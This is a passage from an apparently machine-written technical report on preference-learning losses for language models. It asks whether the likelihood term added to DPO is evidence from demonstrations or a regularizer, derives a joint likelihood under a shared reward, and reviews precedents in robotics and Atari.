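# The likelihood term in single-stage preference losses: demonstration evidence or regularizer?

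## Demonstrations, preference comparisons and the losses trained on them

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, which is not the same as answering requests well. Developers close the gap with further training on two kinds of human data. A *demonstration* is a response that somebody wrote or selected as an example of what the model should produce, with no rejected alternative attached. A *preference comparison* is a prompt with two responses and a label recording which one an annotator preferred. Several training methods minimize a sum with one term for comparisons and another that looks as if it were meant for demonstrations:

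$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta).$$

The first term is the Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) loss, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It favours the preferred response in each pair over the rejected one. The second is the *likelihood term*, which raises the log-probability of some given responses. It appears in the loss as the negative log-likelihood (NLL), weighted by $\lambda \geq 0$.

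This formula has been justified in three different ways. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, treat the likelihood term as evidence. Whoever writes a good answer reveals something about what people value, so demonstrations and comparisons should inform one estimate of the reward. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive the term without assuming a demonstrator. They look for a model that does well even under a pessimistically chosen reward, and the resulting likelihood term protects against rewards that are overestimated because data are limited. The third justification is practical. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that adding the term on preferred responses with a coefficient of 0.2 helped to stabilize DPO training, preserved the desired formatting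 and kept the log-probability of those responses from falling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also gives a practical reason, presenting the sum as a way to make a model generate correct reasoning as well as distinguish it from incorrect reasoning, with a weight of 1 on both terms.

The choice between these readings affects how a training run is set up. If the term is evidence, it should use responses from people who were pursuing the reward, and its weight should reflect how many demonstrations there are relative to comparisons. If it is protection, the responses need only lie where the comparison data are informative, and the weight reflects distrust of the estimated reward. On the practical reading, validation scores determine both choices. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), which presents a model that judges other models' outputs, tried weights of 0.5 and 1 and settled on 1. It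 applied the term only to preferred responses, to avoid making poor ones more likely. The reading also affects how to interpret the reward implicit in the trained model. Under the evidence reading it is a best estimate from all the data, and under the protection reading it is a deliberately cautious estimate. The practical reading gives it no particular interpretation.

### Two kinds of data for one prompt

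*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, includes the sample prompt "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career." For a demonstration, a labeler writes the list, with ideas such as asking for a project in another team or finding a mentor. For a comparison, a model produces two lists and a labeler marks the better one. The labeler might, for example, prefer a list of five concrete suggestions to one that advises the reader to stay positive in five different wordings.

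The comparison shows how A ranks against B but little else, since A may still be a mediocre list. The demonstration is evidence about a much larger set of alternatives, everything the labeler could have written but didn't, but only if we assume that the labeler was trying to write something good and mostly succeeded.

Comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues trained OpenAI's InstructGPT models on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000. Labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a model of comparisons has to allow for noise.

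### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to each next token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y = (y_1,\dots,y_T)$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, $\pi_\theta$ is a *policy* with adjustable weights $\theta$. The prompt is the situation and the entire response counts as a single action. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a set $\mathcal{D}$ of demonstrations and minimizes their average negative log-likelihood,

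$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

If the policy could represent any distribution, minimizing the loss would make it match the response frequencies in the data, so a response that makes up 30% of the demonstrations for a prompt would get probability 0.3. A real network generalizes across prompts, but its target is still these frequencies, regardless of how good the responses are.

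Published weights are hard to compare because of length normalization. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), whose method Llama 3's developers followed, divides the NLL of each response by its length in tokens. With a weight of 1, the total log-probability of a 400-token response therefore has an effective weight of 1/400. This makes little difference if the term is a regularizer, since its weight would be tuned anyway. It matters more if the term is treated as demonstration evidence, because each demonstration should then count as one observation regardless of length.

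### Reward modelling and reinforcement learning

SFT is the first stage of the usual pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The second stage fits a *reward model*, a network that maps a prompt and a response to a number $r(x,y)$. Comparisons do not come with numbers attached, so the fit needs an assumption about how rewards produce labels. The standard one is the *Bradley-Terry model*:

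$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The reward model is trained to minimize $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, averaged over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of comparisons, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The predicted probability that one response is preferred over another is 50% if their rewards are equal and 90% if its reward is higher by 2.2.

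The third stage trains the policy to earn high reward without straying too far from a fixed *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model is reliable only near the responses it was trained on. InstructGPT's developers optimized this objective with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

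In this pipeline, the demonstrations are used to train the SFT model, which then serves as the reference policy and the starting point for the later networks. Their only direct effect on the reward is to set its zero point, because Ouyang and colleagues shifted all rewards so that the demonstrations averaged zero. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change any comparison or the optimal policy, so the shift adds no information about which answers are good. Li and colleagues object to this waste of demonstration data and expect it to hurt most when comparisons are scarce.

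The same pipeline also includes an early likelihood term added for a practical reason. Reinforcement learning had made InstructGPT worse than its predecessor GPT-3 on some public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation. The developers therefore added a log-likelihood term to the objective, computed on ordinary pretraining text rather than demonstrations of good answers. This greatly reduced these declines without lowering labelers' ratings.

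### From the reward to the policy and back

DPO replaces the second and third stages with a single loss. The derivation starts from the KL-regularized objective and asks which policy maximizes it for a given reward, if the policy may take any form. Fix a prompt, write out the KL divergence and divide by $-\beta$, which turns the maximization into a minimization of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

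The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that and defines

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the *KL-regularized optimal policy*, which is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. A small $\beta$ concentrates $\pi^*$ on the responses with the highest rewards, and a large $\beta$ keeps it close to the reference.

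Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for text. The formula is still useful when read backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The intractable part depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is a probability for each label in terms of policies. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, the part of the reward that survives is $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, and the negative log-likelihood of the labels is the DPO loss:

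$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{P}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The policy now also serves as a reward model, and $\hat r_\theta$ is its *implicit reward*. Restricting rewards to this form loses no generality in principle. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards which differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. They also prove that each family of such rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\hat r_\theta$, provided the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability.

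Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ by default. At this value, for the policy to imply that annotators prefer $y_w$ nine times in ten, the two log-ratios must differ by $\log 9 / 0.1 \approx 22$. Training therefore has to multiply the odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ by $9^{10}$, about 3.5 billion. Spread over two responses of 200 tokens each, this is a shift of only 0.055 in log-probability per token.

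Because the loss depends only on a difference, it can fall even when the probability of the preferred response falls, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. Liu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and one comparison in which $a$ beat $b$. The reference policy gives $a$ and $b$ equal probability, so the loss reduces to $\log\big(1 + (\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta\big)$. Any policy with $\pi(b)=0$ and $\pi(a)>0$ minimizes it, including one that produces $c$, the worst of the three, half the time. Adding a likelihood term on $a$ makes $\pi(a)=1$ the only minimizer, whichever of the three justifications one has for adding it.

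### What "single-stage" means

"Single-stage" has more than one meaning. Rafailov and colleagues call DPO single-stage because it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, yet they normally run it after SFT. When no SFT model is available for their data, they first train a reference policy by maximizing the likelihood of the preferred responses, so likelihood training still comes before preference training. Li and colleagues use the term for a procedure that also merges in SFT, although it still alternates between updating a reward model and a policy. The combined loss at the top of this section is single-stage in a stricter sense, because one run minimizes one function of one set of policy weights, and that function includes both the comparisons and the likelihood term. Even then, the reference policy has often already been through SFT, and the responses in the likelihood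 term may have been part of that training.

### Reading a reward off demonstrations

The likelihood term can count as evidence about a reward only if something links rewards to demonstrations, as the Bradley-Terry model links rewards to comparisons. *Inverse reinforcement learning* studies that link by inferring a reward function from behaviour that is assumed to pursue it. The problem has no unique answer without further assumptions, since a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed a remedy that most later work builds on. They assumed that a demonstrator chooses a course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, so that equally good options are equally likely and better ones exponentially more likely. They then looked for the reward that makes the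 observed behaviour most probable, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Fitting raises the reward of road features that the drivers used more often than the current model predicts and lowers the reward of those they used less often. On withheld trips, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the one driven, against 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

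Replace routes by responses, divide the reward by a temperature $\beta$ and weight each response by its probability under the reference policy, and the demonstrator's distribution becomes the KL-regularized optimal policy $\pi^*$. The NLL of a demonstration then splits into two pieces:

$$-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = -\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) - \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}.$$

Training cannot change the first piece. Minimizing the second raises the implicit reward of the demonstrated response and lowers that of others, because the probabilities must sum to one. The DPO loss fits the same implicit reward to the comparisons, so the two datasets can share a joint likelihood. The weak point is the assumption that the demonstrator samples from a reweighted language model. A labeler listing ways to regain enthusiasm for a career is not doing that, and may be more or less consistent in writing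 answers than in judging them.

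## The combined loss that one shared reward implies

The *shared-reward model* assumes that one reward function generated both the demonstrations and the preference comparisons. Together with a model of how demonstrators write and how annotators judge, this assumption determines the loss, including the weight on the likelihood term. We can therefore check published objectives against this loss. An objective that differs from it may still work well, but its likelihood term then needs a justification other than that the demonstrations are evidence about the reward.

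### Deriving the joint likelihood

We want the reward $r$ under which the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ and the comparisons $\mathcal{P}$ are most probable. If the observations are independent of one another once the reward is fixed, their probabilities multiply and their log-probabilities add:

$$\log P(\mathcal{D},\mathcal{P}\mid r) = \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \log P(y\mid x,r) \;+\! \sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{P}} \log P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x,r).$$

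The combined loss has no term for the choice of prompts or the pairs that annotators see, because we assume that this choice carries no information about the reward. Independence fails if the same judgement is counted twice, for example when a response counts as a demonstration only because it won a comparison that is also in $\mathcal{P}$.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the same kind of product for robots that learn from people. It treats every form of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the person is exponentially more likely to choose better options. A comparison is a choice between two options, while a demonstration is a choice among everything the person could have done, although nobody lists those options.

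To fill in the first sum, assume that demonstrators sample from the KL-regularized optimal policy for $r$, so that $P(y\mid x,r)=\pi^*(y\mid x)$. For the second sum, assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same $r$. Both sums are now functions of the reward, and the DPO derivation showed how to write the reward as $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, with $\hat r_\theta=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as its implicit reward, gives

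$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) + \sum_{\mathcal{P}} \log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

This substitution assumes that $\pi_\theta$ can represent the optimal policy for every reward, and that we have not ruled out any rewards in advance. Dividing by $-|\mathcal{P}|$ turns the sums into averages:

$$-\frac{\ell(\theta)}{|\mathcal{P}|} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \frac{|\mathcal{D}|}{|\mathcal{P}|}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\theta).$$

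This is the combined loss from the start of the report, with $\lambda$ no longer free.

The derivation also takes the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as given. Suppose developers made it by fine-tuning on the same demonstrations until it matched their frequencies. The reward that best explains the demonstrations relative to this reference is then a constant, so they add no evidence about which responses are good. The likelihood term instead pulls the policy back towards the reference, since $-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$ equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ plus a constant. Whether the term serves as evidence or as a regularizer can therefore depend on how the reference was made.

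### Five tests for a published objective

Each assumption in the derivation gives a condition that we can check against a published loss.

| Test | What it requires | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Whoever wrote or selected the responses was pursuing the reward | Demonstrators sample from the optimal policy |
| Reward | Both terms imply the same reward, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt | One reward generated both datasets |
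| Normalization | The likelihood term uses a probability distribution over whole responses | The term is the log-probability of an observation |
| Count | With averaged terms, the weight equals the number of demonstrations divided by the number of comparisons | Each observation counts once |
| Temperature | Demonstrators follow the reward at the same $\beta$ that appears in the DPO term | One $\beta$ describes both the demonstrators and the KL penalty |

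A labeler who writes an answer according to the developers' guidelines plausibly passes the source test. The pretraining text in InstructGPT's likelihood term does not, because the people who wrote it weren't answering prompts.

The reward test compares the rewards that the two terms imply. The likelihood term implies $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the comparison term must contain the difference in this quantity between the two responses. If only the comparison term divides the log-ratios by response length, the rewards no longer match, because the comparison term uses reward per token and the likelihood term uses total reward.

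Normalization matters because a demonstration is evidence only relative to its alternatives. If a loss depended only on the scores of the demonstrated responses, a model could reduce the loss by raising the score of every response equally. A language model can't do this because its next-token probabilities sum to one, and so do the probabilities of whole responses, provided that generation always ends.

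The count test is easier to apply with one more definition. The *effective number of demonstrations* is the weight on the averaged likelihood term times the number of comparisons:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \lambda\,|\mathcal{P}|.$$

The effective number of demonstrations is how many the likelihood term represents in the joint likelihood. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons. Counting each observation once would require a weight of about 3.4, and a weight of 1 would make each demonstration count as 0.29 of an observation. If the loss also divided each log-likelihood by a typical length of 400 tokens, a weight of 1 would reduce the effective number to only about 150. Li and colleagues say their weight reflects the relative size of the two datasets, which is consistent with the count test.

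The right count is not always obvious. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses contain less information than 36 separate judgements, because one annotator produced them all in one sitting. Treating them as independent inflates $|\mathcal{P}|$ and makes the count-based weight too low. An effective number within a factor of two or three of the actual number is therefore compatible with the evidence reading, but if the two differ by a factor of a thousand, the weight must represent something else.

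### When the temperatures differ

The joint likelihood uses $\beta$ both as the strength of the KL penalty and as the temperature at which demonstrators follow the reward. Developers choose the penalty strength, but the temperature is a fact about people, so there is no reason to expect the two values to be equal.

Let demonstrators have their own temperature $\beta_D$, so that they write responses with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta_D}$. The definition of $\pi^*$ makes $e^{r}$ proportional to $(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta}$ for a given prompt. Substituting this gives the demonstrators' distribution:

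$$\pi_D(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{C(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1-\beta/\beta_D}\;\pi^*(y\mid x)^{\,\beta/\beta_D}.$$

If $\beta_D$ is larger than $\beta$, demonstrators fall between the reference and the optimal policy. If it is smaller, they favour high-reward responses more strongly than the optimal policy does. $\pi_D$ equals $\pi^*$ only when $\beta_D=\beta$, which makes the plain NLL exact.

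Consider two responses with equal probability under the reference and a reward gap of 1. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy produces the better one with probability $\sigma(1/0.5)\approx 0.88$. A demonstrator with $\beta_D=1$ writes it with probability $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. Plain NLL fits the policy to 0.73, which implies a reward gap of $0.5\times\log(0.73/0.27)\approx 0.5$, half the true value. Annotators also prefer the better response 73% of the time, but from this the DPO term correctly infers a gap of 1. The two terms therefore have different minima even with unlimited data from people who share one reward. With equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons, the combined loss is minimized at a gap of about 0.61 and a policy probability of 0.77.

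Reducing the weight doesn't fix this. Halving it moves the estimated gap from 0.61 to 0.68, and the bias disappears only when the weight reaches zero. The correct likelihood of a demonstration is

$$\log\pi_D(y\mid x) = \frac{\beta}{\beta_D}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log C_\theta(x) + \text{a constant},$$

where $C_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\beta/\beta_D}\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/\beta_D}$. The first term is an NLL with a different weight, and the second is what removes the bias. It is a sum over all possible responses. One could estimate it by averaging $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{\beta/\beta_D}$ over samples from the reference, but for long responses a few samples would dominate the average.

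Developers could also, in principle, set $\beta$ to $\beta_D$ in both terms during training, then convert the policy to the KL penalty $\beta'$ they want, using the distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\beta_D/\beta'}\,\pi_\theta^{\beta_D/\beta'}$. Sampling one token at a time would only approximate this distribution.

The Bradley-Terry formula fixes the unit of reward by setting the annotators' temperature to 1. With DPO's default of $\beta=0.1$, the plain NLL therefore assumes that demonstrators have a tenth of that temperature. If annotators prefer one response to another nine times in ten, demonstrators would have to favour it, relative to the reference, by the factor of 3.5 billion from the previous section. This is less absurd than it sounds, because over a whole response it amounts to a small shift per token. But the assumption still implies that people write far more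 consistently than they judge, whereas the usual complaint is that they judge more consistently than they write.

### One choice rule for both kinds of data

So far demonstrators and annotators follow different rules. Demonstrators weight each response by its reference probability, while annotators look only at the reward. A stricter model applies one rule to both. The distribution $\pi^*$ has a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that removing some options leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. If annotators choose from the pair as demonstrators choose from all responses, the preference probability is

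$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x) = \frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)+\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \sigma\big(\log\pi^*(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi^*(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

The comparison term then contains neither a reference ratio nor $\beta$. Li and colleagues first derive their comparison term this way, then point out that a uniform reference turns it into the Bradley-Terry model. Their derivation drops a factor of $1/\beta$ between two lines. With that factor restored, the equivalence also requires measuring the reward in units of $\beta$. In the two-response example above, annotators under the strict rule would pick the better response 88% of the time rather than 73%.

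When there are only two possible responses, A and B, the strict rule treats demonstrations and comparison wins as draws from the same distribution, so their counts can be added. Suppose seven of ten demonstrations are A, and A wins nine of ten comparisons. The maximum-likelihood policy then gives A a probability of $(7+9)/(10+10)=0.8$. For more than two responses, Li and colleagues derive an estimator that still adds a response's demonstrations to its wins but corrects for the opponents it faced.

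However, the strict rule is hard to believe as a description of annotators. It implies that they favour text with high probability under the reference model, whatever its quality. Every additional token lowers a response's probability, so they would nearly always choose the shorter of two equally good answers. Separate rules for writers and annotators make more sense. A writer has to think of a response, and the reference policy can represent how readily responses come to mind. An annotator doesn't have to think of responses, because both are on the screen. The strict variant is still useful as a second benchmark, because some objectives have no reference policy and could not match the main derivation.

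### What demonstrations add to comparisons

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the two probabilities in each pair. Suppose annotators have compared four answers to a prompt in every combination. Their labels determine three ratios, which give the answers' probabilities relative to one another. With those ratios fixed, the loss is the same whether the four probabilities add up to 0.9 or 0.001. Training a real network does change this total, because of where the network starts and how it generalizes, but the labels contain no information about what the total should be.

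A demonstration's likelihood term contains $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ itself, and raising this log-probability takes probability from the other responses, including those that no annotator has seen. Demonstrations can also connect groups of responses that annotators never compared with each other.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to reach a goal on a grid with a rug in the middle. They compare a path that crosses the rug with one that avoids it. A preference for the second path rules out every reward that favours walking on the rug, but gives no information about the goal, since both paths end there. A demonstrated path around the rug rules out the same rewards. It also rules out those that favour getting the rug dirty and those that make the goal undesirable, since the demonstrator could have stopped elsewhere.

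With both demonstrations and comparisons, we can in principle also estimate the demonstrators' temperature, $\beta_D$. Demonstrations alone determine only $r/\beta_D$, so a strong preference expressed noisily looks the same as a weak one expressed consistently. Comparisons measure the reward in units of annotator noise. Where the two datasets cover the same responses, the ratio of the two estimates gives $\beta_D$ in those units.

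Even both kinds of data together don't determine the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. We can use the joint likelihood to tell which answer to a prompt is best, but not whether that answer is better than the best answer to another prompt.

### Precedents in robotics and Atari games

Roboticists combined the two kinds of data in this way several years before the language-model objectives in this report appeared. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, describe preference queries as "comparatively more accurate but less informative than demonstrations". In their method, DemPref, a person first steers a robot by remote control. The system forms a probability distribution over rewards from these demonstrations, then updates it with the person's answers to pairwise comparisons. Both steps infer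 the same reward, a weighted sum of known features, but demonstrations and comparisons have separate consistency parameters. (In these papers the parameter multiplies the reward, so a larger value means more consistent choices, the opposite of temperature in this report.) In a study with 15 participants and a robot arm, users rated DemPref as more successful at learning what they wanted than a method that used only demonstrations.

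Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, extended the method and proved that collecting demonstrations first yields at least as much information as collecting them last. The advantage comes from using the demonstrations to choose the comparison questions. With a fixed dataset, the order makes no difference because the joint likelihood is a product. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments where their system could choose which feedback to request. Demonstrations were best early on, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning.

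Both DemPref papers give a formula that fails the normalization test. It makes the probability of reward weights $w$ after the demonstrations proportional to $\exp(\beta^D\, w\cdot\Phi)$, where $\Phi$ is the sum of the demonstrated features. This omits the denominator, a sum over all the trajectories the person could have demonstrated, which also depends on $w$. If a feature has the same positive value on every possible trajectory, demonstrations give no information about its weight, yet the formula assigns higher probability to larger weights.

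Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used a method that is further from a joint likelihood, although it is often cited as a precedent. They trained agents on nine games without giving them access to the score. In policy training, they used the demonstrations through a weighted loss that pushed the estimated value of the expert's actions above that of other actions by a fixed margin, and they tuned the weight. In their basic setup, the reward model learned only from comparisons, most of them generated by a program with access to the true score. In another version, they also added comparisons between clips from the demonstrations and clips of the agent's early play, automatically labelling the demonstration clip as preferred.

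Adding demonstrations to policy training helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress. Much of this benefit comes from exploration. An agent that has seen how to reach a distant room can go there and receive feedback about it, whatever the demonstrations imply about the reward. The automatic comparisons are a better test of whether demonstrations are evidence about the reward, and their results are more mixed. They improved performance in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge and made no significant difference in most other games. In Breakout they lowered performance because the human demonstrator had not discovered the best strategy, tunneling behind the wall of bricks.

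### Supervised fine-tuning as implicit reward learning

If the likelihood term is evidence about a reward, then ordinary supervised fine-tuning is already reward learning, even without comparisons. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, set out to prove this. They begin with a policy that should match the expert's distribution while staying close to the reference:

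$$\min_\pi\; D_f(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_E) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_E$ are the distributions of the policy's and the expert's behaviour, and $D_f$ is an *f-divergence*, one of a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. Every f-divergence has a conjugate function $f^*$, which lets us rewrite the problem as a search over rewards. For each reward, the inner problem is the usual KL-regularized one, and they substitute its solution. They then choose *total variation*, half the total absolute difference between the distributions, and take its conjugate to be $f^*(t)=t$. This leaves the log-likelihood of the expert's responses, up to constants.

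The conclusion is sound, but the derivation has a gap. The conjugate of total variation equals $t$ only for $t$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, and Wang and colleagues do not state a bound. Without one, $f^*(t)=t$ belongs to a different measure, which is zero if the distributions are identical and infinite otherwise. Minimizing that measure requires the policy to copy the expert exactly, so the KL penalty has no effect. This explains their observation that the penalty drops out of supervised fine-tuning. To compensate, they propose a lower learning rate, which raised a Mistral model's length-controlled win rate after DPO from 15.6% to 21.5% on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark. That improvement doesn't depend on the derivation.

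Bounding the reward changes the result, as an example in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows. A prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference, and there is one demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning moves all probability to the demonstrated response. If the reward must lie between 0 and $R$, the best fit gives that response a reward of $R$ and the others 0. The other two then keep a combined probability of $2/(2+e^{R/\beta})$, or 0.21 for $R=1$ and $\beta=0.5$. (The paper's table gives this value to each of the two, but then the three probabilities would sum to more than one.) Reward learning and supervised fine-tuning therefore give the same result only if rewards can be arbitrarily large, as the joint likelihood above assumes.

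Wang and colleagues also tried training on the SFT and DPO losses together. They put an adjustable coefficient on the DPO loss and halved or doubled it depending on how accurately the model ranked the pairs. Every configuration they tried gave poor results. The losses also conflicted when training alternated between them. The model won 12.9% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons after the third round of DPO, but only 8.4% after the next round of SFT. Wang and colleagues suggest that joint training may work better where demonstrations are closer to optimal behaviour.

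These results do not refute the shared-reward model, because a coefficient that follows ranking accuracy is unrelated to the number of demonstrations. A temperature mismatch would also produce this kind of conflict. The DPO runs used $\beta=0.01$, and at that value the plain NLL assumes that the demonstrators' temperature is a hundredth of the annotators'. If the true ratio is higher, the likelihood term keeps shrinking the reward differences that the comparisons establish. The experiments cannot distinguish this explanation from others, such as the two datasets reflecting different standards of quality.

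### Ability and preference

The most serious objection to treating demonstrations as evidence is that people do not always do what they would like to see done. Robots with many joints are hard to control, so a clumsy demonstration may only show that the controls are awkward. Bıyık and colleagues add that habits and biases distort behaviour even when control is easy, and cite research suggesting that people want autonomous cars to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Similarly, a labeler may recognize an elegant proof but be unable to write one. The joint likelihood would then treat the absence of elegant proofs from the demonstrations as evidence that elegance has little value, while the same person's comparisons suggest the opposite.

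One reply is to give demonstrators a higher temperature, as the separate consistency parameters in the robotics papers allow. Each demonstration then provides weaker evidence about the reward. For two responses of nearly equal reward, the information that one demonstration provides about the difference is proportional to $1/\beta_D^2$, so doubling the temperature cuts it to a quarter. As the temperature grows without limit, the information from demonstrations approaches zero.

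That reply works if the errors are random, so that people still produce better responses more often than worse ones, but not if what people do differs systematically from what they want. If drivers consistently drive more aggressively than they would want their car to, no positive temperature makes their driving evidence that they want a more timid car. Raising the temperature only weakens the wrong inference. More data doesn't help either if demonstrations and comparisons grow in proportion, because their relative weight stays the same.

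A better reply treats the labelers' ability as a limit on the options they choose from. Jeon and colleagues warn that the set of options behind a demonstration is unobserved, and that a wrong guess about it can lead to a wrong reward. In the joint likelihood, the reference policy represents this set. If labelers can rarely write elegant proofs and the reference gives those proofs a correspondingly low probability, their absence from the demonstrations is hardly evidence that they deserve a low reward. The obvious reference is a model fine-tuned on the labelers' own writing, but if they were pursuing the reward when they wrote it, the model learns their preferences along with their limitations, and the demonstrations add no further evidence about the reward. Using half of the demonstrations for the reference and the other half for the likelihood term has the same problem. To separate ability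 from preference, developers need either text that the same people wrote for other purposes or comparisons that include responses better than those people can write.

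## Learning a reward model and a policy together in two levels

The combined loss trains one network that serves as both policy and reward model. Li and colleagues' method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), starts from the same joint likelihood but uses two networks, an explicit reward model and a policy that must be optimal for it. AIHF treats demonstrations as evidence more directly than a single loss can, because the demonstrations change a reward model that researchers can inspect and test separately from the policy.

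### One optimization inside another

Let $r_\phi$ be the reward model, with weights $\phi$. If we treat a whole response as one action, AIHF solves

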